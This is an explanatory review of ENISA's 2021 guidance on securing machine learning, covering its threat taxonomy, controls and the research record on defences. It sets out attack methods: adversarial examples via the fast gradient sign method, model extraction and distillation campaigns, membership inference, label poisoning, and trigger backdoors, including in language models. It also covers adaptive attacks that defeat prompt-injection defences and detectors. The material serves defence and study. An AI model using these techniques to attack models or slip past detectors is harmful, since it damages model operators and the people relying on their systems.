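# ENISA's 2021 Report "Securing Machine Learning Algorithms"

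## Where the report came from and how it classifies algorithms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to do a task from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. They can tamper with the examples a system learns from, or feed a finished system inputs that trick it into a wrong answer. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is a guide to such attacks and what organisations can do about them. It classifies common machine learning algorithms, names six main threats to them, traces the threats to weaknesses, and matches 37 security controls to those weaknesses.

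ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was founded in 2004 and works under *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act. According to the European Commission's web page *Cybersecurity Act*, the Act gave the agency a permanent mandate, more resources and a central role in certifying products and services. ENISA's duties also include analysing emerging technologies and offering advice and best practices, as set out in Prighter's online copy of the Act's *Article 9*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace the Act. Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, reported a provisional timetable with a plenary vote in March 2027.

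ENISA published "Securing Machine Learning Algorithms" on 14 December 2021 as non-binding guidance. Its legal notice describes it as information only, not a legal act, and warns that it may not reflect the state of the art. ENISA lists the intended readers as public authorities, industry (including small firms), AI developers, security professionals, academics and standards bodies. The report seems to be aimed mainly at project teams that have to secure a particular application.

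### The 2020 threat landscape

The 2021 report makes little sense without ENISA's much broader survey, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). The survey opens with a lifecycle of twelve phases, from defining a business goal through data gathering, training, tuning and maintenance to "business understanding", in which a company assesses what the model is worth to it. ENISA then listed the assets at each phase, meaning anything of value that needs protection, in six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts such as access control lists. It identified threats by considering how each asset might fail.

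ENISA counted 74 threats in eight categories: nefarious activity, eavesdropping and hijacking, physical attacks, unintentional damage, failures or malfunctions, outages, disasters and legal threats. The list includes doctored inputs and planted backdoors, but also floods, vendor lock-in and poor documentation. Many entries appear more than once. For instance, "Compromise of model frameworks" is listed under nefarious activity, unintentional damage and malfunctions. A recount of the annex gives 72 distinct names.

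The survey did not provide remedies. The last of the five steps in ENISA's method was to find the vulnerabilities that let each threat succeed. ENISA largely left this step for "further works" because vulnerabilities depend on how a particular system is used, and the survey was meant to apply to every sector. The survey also called for an "AI toolbox" of concrete mitigation measures, and on the day it was published, ENISA promised to develop controls for the threats it had identified. The 2021 report delivers the first large part of that work. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* likewise presents it as the agency's response to concerns in the survey about data poisoning and adversarial attacks, with further guidance to follow.

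### How ENISA made the report

ENISA prepared the report in three stages, all based on a literature review of more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security.

In the first stage, ENISA drafted a classification of algorithms and a lifecycle, then revised the draft after interviewing members of its ad hoc working group on AI cybersecurity. In the second stage, it added threats from the security literature to the 2020 threats, selected those that affect machine learning algorithms, leaving out threats to supporting infrastructure, and identified the weakness behind each. In the third stage, it matched controls to the weaknesses. It took some controls from research papers and the rest from ISO 27001/2, the international standards for managing information security, and NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ENISA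 included conventional controls because machine learning applications are also vulnerable to ordinary attacks, which a team could miss if it defended only against more exotic ones.

The working group contributed to every stage. ENISA set it up in 2020 and listed fifteen members that year, including people from Airbus, Mastercard, AXA, the German and Dutch cybersecurity authorities, the Italian data protection authority and several universities. Europol, the European Defence Agency and the standards body ETSI were observers. The group has a good range of practical experience, but it is less useful as an independent check because it had already supported the 2020 survey from which the threats came.

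ENISA calls its literature review systematic, but its description of the method doesn't give the search terms, the databases or the criteria for including or excluding papers. ENISA also ran no experiments. The report collects and sorts what researchers and standards bodies had proposed by 2021, and ENISA acknowledges that the machine-learning-specific controls "are not validated in depth".

### The grid and the lifecycle

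ENISA sorts algorithms first by how they learn. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", or houses with their prices. The task is called classification if the label is a category and regression if it is a number. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, either by grouping similar points (clustering) or by reducing many variables to a few (dimensionality reduction). In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the rewards it receives.

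Besides the learning paradigm, ENISA lists each algorithm's main domain of use, the type of data it takes in, and two other properties.

One property ENISA uses to classify algorithms is explainability. An algorithm is globally explainable if a user can tell which features of the data matter to the trained model, and locally explainable if a user can tell why a particular input led to a particular output. Full explainability requires both. ENISA includes this property partly because European data protection law addresses the explanation of automated decisions.

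The other property is what ENISA calls "accuracy", meaning whether the algorithm attaches a probability to its answer, as when a classifier reports a cat with 95% probability. The name is confusing because accuracy normally means the share of answers that are right, and most people in the field would call this property confidence. A model can be 95% confident and wrong, which is what an attacker tries to bring about. The property is worth recording because an attacker who can see the probabilities learns more from each query than one who sees only the answer.

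ENISA's worked example is the recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences. Earlier items in a sequence influence how it handles later ones. The table shows how ENISA classifies it.

| Dimension | Values ENISA uses | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning paradigm | Supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement | Supervised |
| Subtype | Classification, regression, clustering, dimensionality reduction, "rewarding" | Regression |
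| Domain | Computer vision; language and speech processing; classic data science | Computer vision; language and speech processing |
| Data type | Image, video, text, time series, structured data | All except structured data |
| Explainability | Fully, globally or not explainable | Not explainable |
| Reports a probability | Yes, or left blank | Left blank |

When one algorithm extends another, ENISA places the newer algorithm's box inside the older one's. For example, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes inside the recurrent network's box because it is a later member of the same family.

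Alongside the grid, the report sets out a lifecycle of ten stages: data collection, data cleaning, data preprocessing, model design, model training, model testing, optimisation (tuning the model's settings), model evaluation, model deployment and monitoring. It drops the business phases at either end of the twelve-phase 2020 lifecycle, as well as transfer learning, the practice of further training someone else's trained model. Omitting transfer learning is awkward because teams must decide for themselves at which stage a downloaded model enters the lifecycle, although ENISA does list unsafe borrowed models among the weaknesses that expose a system to poisoning. ENISA also places data creation outside the lifecycle, but this matters less because it asks teams to vet their sources at the collection stage.

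### Checking the grid against its annex

Annex A of the report applies the classification algorithm by algorithm, and it is in poorer shape than the text that introduces it.

ENISA writes that it selected 40 of the most commonly used algorithms, and *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement released with the report, repeats the figure. However, the annex has 42 rows: 21 supervised, 13 unsupervised, five reinforcement learning, and three with a slash in place of a learning paradigm. Those three are gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which ENISA labels "optimisation". They are procedures for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The neural networks in the list rely on them, but nobody deploys them on their own to answer queries. Excluding them leaves 39 algorithms, which doesn't match the stated 40 either.

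Some rows are wrong. ENISA lists the hidden Markov model under reinforcement learning, but the model involves no rewards. It infers a sequence of unseen states from observations, such as the words spoken in a recording. A year earlier, ENISA had classed it as supervised. ENISA lists MobileNet, a compact neural network best known for classifying images, under unsupervised clustering. The only reference in that row is the paper on EfficientNet, a close relative that ENISA correctly lists under supervised classification. ENISA also lists "Monte Carlo algorithm" under reinforcement learning, but defines it in the general computer science sense, as a randomised procedure that may occasionally return a wrong result.

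ENISA lists GPT-3, the text-generating language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as supervised classification. There is an argument for that, because in training the model predicts the next fragment of text from a fixed vocabulary, which is formally a choice among categories, and the text itself supplies the right answer. The same argument should apply to WaveNet, which generates sound one sample at a time. ENISA describes both models as autoregressive, meaning that each new piece of output depends on the earlier ones, but it puts WaveNet under unsupervised learning with the subtype "NLP task". It never defines that subtype or another one, "anomaly detection". It gives no subtype at all for the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces fake samples and the other is trained to spot them.

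Some of the annex's columns are inconsistent or incomplete. In most of the report's text, "learning paradigm" means supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. In the annex, the "learning paradigm" column lists classification, clustering and so on, while the three paradigms appear under "data environments". The explainability column is blank for 24 of the 42 algorithms, including all the unsupervised and reinforcement learning ones. The Gaussian mixture model is not marked as reporting a probability, although ENISA defines it as probabilistic.

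ENISA states that the taxonomy "is not meant to be complete or exhaustive" and exists only to support the security analysis. This accounts for some gaps. For instance, graph neural networks work on graphs, but ENISA lists their data type as images, presumably because the grid has no place for graphs. Being incomplete doesn't excuse incorrect entries, such as those for the hidden Markov model and MobileNet, or the incorrect total of 40.

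The second half of the answer is better because it supplies a test, which is that an error matters if it would lead somebody to the wrong threats. ENISA applies this test when it leaves audio out of language processing, reasoning that the choice makes no difference to the threats. By the same test, the three optimisation methods are unnecessary but harmless, and the mislabelled columns are only a nuisance. The MobileNet error does matter, because ENISA describes one form of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the labels on training data, as specific to supervised learning. A team that trusted the annex's entry for MobileNet would rule out that threat while training an image classifier on labelled photographs.

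### What the classification is for

That is almost the only mistake of its kind a reader could make, because label corruption is the only threat that ENISA ties to a single learning paradigm. ENISA said the classification was meant to create a "logical link between threats and security controls". In practice, it maps both to the ten lifecycle stages and makes little use of the grid of algorithms. Neither table has a column for paradigm, domain or data type. ENISA can still say that it mapped everything to the taxonomy, because it counts the lifecycle as part of the taxonomy.

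ENISA concludes that the controls "can be applied to all algorithms", and that only the techniques for carrying them out may be specific to certain types. This is plainly right for a control like restricting who has access to the training data. The report repeatedly ties techniques to deep neural networks. Its example of a specific technique is defensive distillation, which works only for neural networks and trains them so that small changes to the input have less effect. It also describes detectors for adversarial inputs, and one of its methods for protecting private data, in terms of deep neural networks. But its grid of algorithms has no category for deep neural networks. Convolutional networks, LSTMs and GPT-3 are scattered among decision trees and linear regression, so readers have to work out from the descriptions which techniques suit a given model.

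The classification is somewhat useful in the bibliography, where ENISA tags sources by data type and kind of learning. Someone defending a time series forecasting system can use the tags to find relevant papers. The classification also helps readers judge how fully the report covers "all algorithms". ENISA notes that it found more worked-out techniques for supervised learning because most of the research deals with it. A team running a reinforcement learning system gets the same list of controls as other teams, but fewer tried ways to implement them.

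## The threats, and how the report matches them to controls

The report lists six threats, ranging from attacks that exist only in machine learning to mishaps that can affect any software. It divides four of them into a total of seven sub-threats and marks the lifecycle stages at which each is likely to occur.

| Threat | Sub-threat | What happens | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | | An attacker changes an input slightly to get a wrong output | Monitoring |
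| | Adversarial examples made with inside knowledge | The attacker uses details of the model to work out the change | Monitoring |
| Oracle | | An attacker learns about the model or its training data from its answers | Monitoring |
| Poisoning | | An attacker alters data or the model to change its behaviour | All except testing and evaluation |
| | Label modification | The attacker corrupts the labels on training data | Collection, cleaning, preprocessing, training |
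| Model or data disclosure | | Information about the model or its data leaks | All |
| | Data disclosure | Data that the algorithm handles leaks | All |
| | Model disclosure | The model's internal values leak | Model design onwards |
| Compromise of components | | An attacker subverts a library or development tool | All |
| Failure or malfunction | | The application breaks down or becomes unavailable | Deployment, monitoring |
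| | Human error | Someone misuses or mishandles the application | All |
| | Denial of service | Badly formed or specially built inputs overload the model | Monitoring |
| | Unreported incident | A project team fails to tell the incident response team | All |

Evasion and oracle attacks appear only at the monitoring stage because that is when the model is in live use. Poisoning can begin as soon as a team starts collecting data. ENISA also lists it at deployment and monitoring, presumably because an attacker can tamper with a finished model and because some systems keep learning after release.

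Disclosure covers data leaks through weak access controls, careless handling, or a supplier who needs the data to train the model. A typical compromise would be malicious code in an open-source library the developers use. A failure may be accidental or caused by an attack. One such attack is a "sponge example", an input built to make the model compute for so long that it can't serve other users. ENISA leaves out cases where a model isn't accurate enough for its job.

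The entries under failure are somewhat muddled. ENISA marks failure at two stages but human error, supposedly one form of it, at all ten. It also lists a team's neglecting to report an incident, which may prolong a failure but doesn't cause one.

### Evasion

Evasion works because many tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

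Suppose the model takes 1,000 input values, its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and it blocks anything that scores above zero. An attacker who can change each value by no more than 0.01 lowers the score most by lowering every value that has a positive weight and raising every value that has a negative one. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5, so an input that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and gets through.

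The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than 0.01. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with weights of the same size, the same change to each input would move the score by about 75. Random changes of the same size move the score much less because they mostly cancel out. In the 1,000-input example, with every weight at 0.05 or −0.05, they would typically move it by about 0.016.

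Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method uses the cost function J, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker calculates the gradient of J with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each input value would make the answer more wrong or less. The attacker then moves every value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

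x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and x′ the adversarial example. The calculation takes little processing power because developers already compute gradients in much the same way to train the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε set at 0.25. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. They could also change a network's answer on photographs using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

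The method requires the model's parameters, so ENISA includes a sub-threat for attackers who know everything about the model ("white box") or part of it ("grey box"). Keeping the parameters secret only partly protects a model, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In one of the digit experiments, a network with a normal error rate of about 1% misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model on similar data, find changes that fool it, and use them on the real target.

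### Oracle attacks

An oracle attack consists of sending inputs to a model and studying its outputs, so the attacker doesn't have to break in and may need only an ordinary customer account.

In model extraction, the attacker tries to build a working copy of the model. A linear model with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 weights and one constant, so the attacker has 1,001 unknowns to find. If the model returns its exact score, each query gives the attacker one equation, and 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. If it returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search for the point at which the answer flips, which takes many more queries. To copy a neural network, attackers usually collect many of its answers and train a second model to imitate them.

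Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on similar new ones. An attacker can submit somebody's record and compare the model's confidence with its confidence on records known not to be in the training data. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular disease, the attacker can infer that the person has that disease. ENISA also mentions inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct the training data.

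Developers of large language models now report large-scale copying of their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. This technique, called distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and companies routinely use it with their own products. Anthropic counted more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which it said redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

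Distillation can give the copier much of the original model's ability at a fraction of the cost but, unlike solving the equations for a linear model, it doesn't recover the original's parameters.

ENISA's controls for oracle attacks include tighter access rights, less informative outputs and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the results. Anthropic's response included building tools that look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. ENISA has a control for detecting attacks, but matches it to evasion, not to oracle attacks. None of the 37 controls caps the number of queries a user can send.

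ENISA treats oracle attacks separately from disclosure, though it concedes that they could count as a form of it. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who sought the reasoning that OpenAI's models generate but don't show to users. They manipulated their exchanges with the models to extract it, without compromising a database or breaking any encryption.

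### Poisoning

In the simplest form of poisoning, an attacker changes the labels on training data but not the data itself. ENISA's example is an image recogniser trained on many images of dogs labelled as cats. Random label changes make the model less accurate overall, while selective changes cause the particular mistake the attacker wants.

To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training examples, such as a small sticker on pictures of stop signs, and labels them all "speed limit". The model learns to associate the sticker with that label. It still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it does well in tests, and it fails only when someone puts the sticker on a sign.

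Label modification and backdoors overlap, since planting a backdoor often involves false labels, but they call for different defences. ENISA notes that enlarging the training dataset dilutes poison meant to lower a model's performance, but works less well against backdoors. For these it suggests STRIP, a technique that disturbs an input in various ways and checks how much the predictions change. They vary a lot for a normal input, whereas an input containing a trigger tends to get the same prediction every time. It is odd, then, that ENISA lists label modification as its own sub-threat but not backdoors.

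### From threat to control

Annex B of ENISA's report lists the vulnerabilities and controls for each threat, and Annex C suggests ways to carry out the controls. For example, one vulnerability listed for evasion is a lack of training on adversarial attacks. The matching control is to add adversarial examples to the training dataset, and Annex C names five versions of that technique.

The chain is useful when several threats share a weakness. Poor management of access rights contributes to oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure, the compromise of components and human error. ENISA prescribes the same control for all five, giving people only the access their role requires, so a team can see that this control is worth applying early.

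In many other rows, the vulnerability is simply the absence of the control. For example, the report matches "No detection of poisoned samples in the training dataset" with removing suspicious samples from that dataset, and it matches an application that isn't part of the cyber-resilience strategy with adding it to the strategy. A team can learn from these rows what to do, but not how to find out whether it has the problem.

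At least one row looks like a mistake. When a model's outputs reveal too much about the model, ENISA usually recommends reducing the information in the outputs. But under data disclosure, it recommends staff awareness training for the same vulnerability.

ENISA sorts its 37 controls into three categories, and a count of the entries in Annex C shows where the advice in each comes from.

| Category | Controls | Advice from security standards | Techniques from research | No technique |
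|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 21 | 12 | 4 |

Any security department would recognise the organisational controls, such as documentation, asset inventories and compliance with the law. The technical controls include risk analysis, checks on software components and protection for test environments. The controls specific to machine learning include adversarial training, detectors for adversarial examples and differential privacy.

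These categories don't separate the controls cleanly. ENISA classes awareness training as specific to machine learning, but lists removing poisoned samples from training data as an ordinary technical control. A team that looked only at the machine-learning category would miss one of the main defences against poisoning.

Annex C gives no technique for four controls. The entries for assessing how exposed a model is and for making sure it can cope with the environment it will operate in are blank. For the other two controls, federated learning and the use of models to which adversarial examples transfer less easily, ENISA gives only references. The gap matters less for federated learning, which is already a technique for training a model across several servers without moving the data off them.

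Some entries that do contain advice aren't much more useful. For detecting and responding to incidents, ENISA recommends continuity plans, disaster recovery, backups and a public relations strategy, the same list it gives for cyber-resilience. Nothing on the list would help detect an attack, even though ENISA elsewhere sensibly defines the control as collecting the right logs and setting up rules to spot attacks on the application.

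### A fraud classifier with outside labels

Suppose a bank retrains a fraud classifier every month on card transactions that an outside company has labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Someone at that company works with a gang that uses stolen cards to buy gift cards. Out of 100,000 transactions, 1,000 are fraudulent, and the insider marks 200 gift card frauds as legitimate. Only 0.2% of the labels are wrong, but a fifth of the known fraud is now labeled legitimate, all of it the kind the gang commits.

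The bank's team would look up label modification in Annex B and find one vulnerability, "Use of unreliable source to label data", and one control, "Ensure reliable sources are used". ENISA's definition of that control rightly focuses on whether the team can trust the people who supply the labels. But the only advice in Annex C is to manage interconnections with external systems by regularly checking that the inventory of them is complete.

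That advice comes from conventional network security, and it wouldn't stop this attack. The labelling company's connection would be in the inventory, and the false labels would arrive through it along with the correct ones.

The team would do better to read the entries for poisoning in general. There, ENISA recommends checking data for anomalies and having a person review the important items. It also names RONI ("reject on negative impact"), in which the team trains the model with and without a batch of data and discards the batch if it makes the model worse on examples the team already trusts. To catch this insider, the trusted examples would have to include enough gift card fraud, perhaps from cases customers had reported. Security requirements for suppliers would also help, but ENISA matches that control to the compromise of components and to failures, not to poisoning.

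### How often the attacks happen

ENISA doesn't estimate how common any of its threats are. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three reported evasion (2.1% of the sample) and two poisoning (1.4%). Of the rest, six described data breaches, four ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

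Even the five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases resembles the fraud example. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

These percentages aren't reliable rates because the numbers are tiny, Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and practitioners can report only the attacks they notice. The count also missed some cases. In answer to a later question, one respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what would trip the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had found. ENISA specifically warns about this combination, in which an oracle attack is used to prepare for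 evasion.

Still, there is reason to think such attacks were uncommon at the time. Respondents who called poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise suggests that practitioners may be only modestly concerned because companies give outsiders little access to their models. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which drew on the AI Incident Database and the research literature, found that convolutional neural networks were among the most frequent targets, but a collection of published attacks can't show how often attacks happen in practice.

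When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about the most pressing security challenges, without first mentioning any particular attack, conventional problems came up 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Model stealing came up once. These answers support ENISA's decision to fill more than half of its list with conventional controls.

That last result has not held up well. Anyone can now open an account and query a leading language model. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about the copying of American models. They accused six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named in February, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The figures in these cases come from the companies that say their models were copied, and from their own government. But several developers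 have reported the same kind of activity, and the numbers far exceed anything on record for evasion or poisoning.

In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed the largest single campaign with a published figure to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which wouldn't look strange for a busy legitimate user, so a defender who examined accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected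 copiers. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, its new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

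## How well the machine-learning-specific controls hold up

ENISA names research techniques for ten of its 16 machine-learning-specific controls, but gives no test results for the techniques. Results for several of them were already available in 2021, and some were very poor. The most informative tests use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get past it. A defence can do well against older attacks only because those attacks were not designed to defeat it.

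### Adversarial training

One control is to add adversarial examples to the training data. In ordinary training, developers adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make its average error, J, as small as possible. In adversarial training, they first look for the small change δ that makes the error on each example as large as possible, and then adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered example:

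min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over all training examples x with their correct answers y, and no entry in δ may exceed a set limit. Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with a series of small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method. Each step requires a separate gradient calculation, so training with a seven-step search takes roughly eight times as much computation.

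Adversarial training has the best record among the defences against evasion. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. They ran most of the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and usually changed each colour value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can't normally see. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly and practically none of the altered ones. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially still classified 47% of the altered ones correctly.

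The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight percentage points, to about 87%. If every mistake is equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only when more than about one input in seven is an attack, because at lower rates it causes more errors than it prevents. It may be worthwhile at lower rates in a malware filter, where one missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm.

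These figures are now old, and defences have since improved a lot. By the end of 2024, the best network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, correctly classified about 75% of the same photographs after changes of the same size, and about 94% of unaltered ones. An attacker could still fool it on about a quarter of the images. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

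ENISA lists five versions of adversarial training without ranking them, though they differ greatly in strength. Cascade adversarial training, for example, uses examples made for one model to train another. Against changes half as large as those in the main test, it kept only 15% accuracy, while Madry's version kept over 70%. ENISA cites the cascade paper under this control and Madry's under a separate control, choosing a resilient model design. It also doesn't mention that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, although one of its references for the control is called *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*.

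### Defences that hide the gradient

Defensive distillation, ENISA's example of a resilient design, seemed to work very well at first. Developers train one network, then train a second on the first's output probabilities, such as "70% cat, 30% dog", instead of on plain labels such as "cat". During training, they divide the network's raw scores by a large number called the temperature. They stop dividing after training, which pushes the probability of the network's predicted label close to 100%.

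If the temperature is 100 and the divided scores for two classes differ by 3 during training, the network gives the leading class a probability of about 95%. Without the division, the scores differ by 300, and the other class's probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer typically rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attacker who relies on it can't tell which way to change the input. The network still makes the same mistakes, because dividing both scores by 100 never changed which was higher, and the defence has only made those mistakes harder to find.

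In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, described attacks that succeeded every time against networks trained with defensive distillation. Earlier attacks had succeeded about 0.5% of the time. ENISA's bibliography lists this paper and the one that proposed defensive distillation twice each. Under the control that recommends distillation, ENISA cites both entries for the proposal and neither for Carlini and Wagner's paper.

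Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and by 2018 they knew it was an incomplete defence. ENISA nevertheless recommends it by name, as its only technique for reducing the information in a model's outputs.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they tested relied on some form of it, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially. Five of the defences they tested altered the input before classifying it, which is another control on ENISA's list. For four of these five, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the developers reported with the accuracy that remained under an adaptive attack. The fifth, attacked on images of handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs and a harder test than CIFAR-10.

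| Change to the input | Images | Developers' figure | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| "Purify" the image with a second model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Convert colours to a coarse scale, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The first row covers the paper that ENISA cites for randomising inputs. The defence's developers had considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. It turned out to be feasible, because an attacker can estimate the average effect from a sample of the choices. The last row shows that adding a control does not always improve protection. Adversarial training did better alone than with the coarse colour scale, because the developers of the combination had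 trained it against a weaker attack.

A team can run its own checks for this problem. Any classifier's accuracy should fall to zero when an attacker can change an image without limit. If it doesn't, the test attack is too weak. It's also a bad sign if an attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it. Athalye and colleagues published a list of such checks three years before ENISA's report, but their paper isn't in ENISA's bibliography.

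The same has since happened to defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences against prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) and against attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of their developers had reported success rates near zero.

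### Detectors

A system can try to recognise and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. ENISA suggests attaching a small detector network to the main one, and cites a design by Metzen and colleagues that takes its input from the main network's inner layers.

Carlini and Wagner tested this design and nine other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). This design caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attacker who didn't know about the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it completely. The changes to the images had to be about a third larger than without the detector, but they were still invisible.

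Keeping the detector secret helped little. In a test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data and attacked one using only their knowledge of the other. The attack worked 84% of the time, and 98% with somewhat larger changes to the images. All ten detectors they tested failed against an attacker who targeted them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

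ENISA also lists this paper in its bibliography, with the words "Defense still has a long way" in front of its title. It cites the paper under resilient model design and, oddly, under differential privacy, but not under detectors.

### Controls against poisoning

RONI, which discards training data that makes a model worse, had a mixed record in its original use, spam filtering. In *Misleading learners* (2009), Nelson and colleagues tested it against emails stuffed with common words, which taught the filter to treat ordinary mail as spam. RONI caught all of them without discarding any legitimate email. It failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because these hardly affect the filter's overall accuracy. RONI would probably miss a backdoor too, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

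RONI also takes a lot of compute, because each batch needs its own training run. Retraining a thousand times is feasible for a spam filter but not for a large language model.

STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the prediction changes. In its developers' tests on image classifiers, it missed fewer than 1% of inputs containing a trigger, with a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean inputs. But it relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. An attacker could plant a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image. Disturbing the image might then stop the trigger from working, and the prediction would change as it does for a clean input.

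STRIP is designed to screen inputs while a system is running, but ENISA lists it as a check on the model before release. At that stage, the team's test images probably won't contain the trigger, so STRIP will have nothing to detect. Running it over the training data could work, though ENISA warns that the technique is slow and may be infeasible for large datasets.

The third control, enlarging the training dataset, is meant to dilute poisoned data. In the earlier fraud example, an insider had marked 200 gift card frauds as legitimate among 100,000 transactions. If the bank added 900,000 similar transactions with trustworthy labels, it would gain about 1,800 correctly labelled gift card frauds, and the false labels would influence the model much less.

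Dilution works there because the new data contradicts the poison. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it doesn't train the model to ignore the trigger. This probably helps to explain the results of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same at every size, at around 250, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The poison could therefore make up a far smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest and still work. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

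The main experiments planted a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and subtler behaviour may need more poisoned documents. Even so, anyone who can publish web pages that developers later collect could easily produce 250 documents. Gathering more data from such sources gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned documents.

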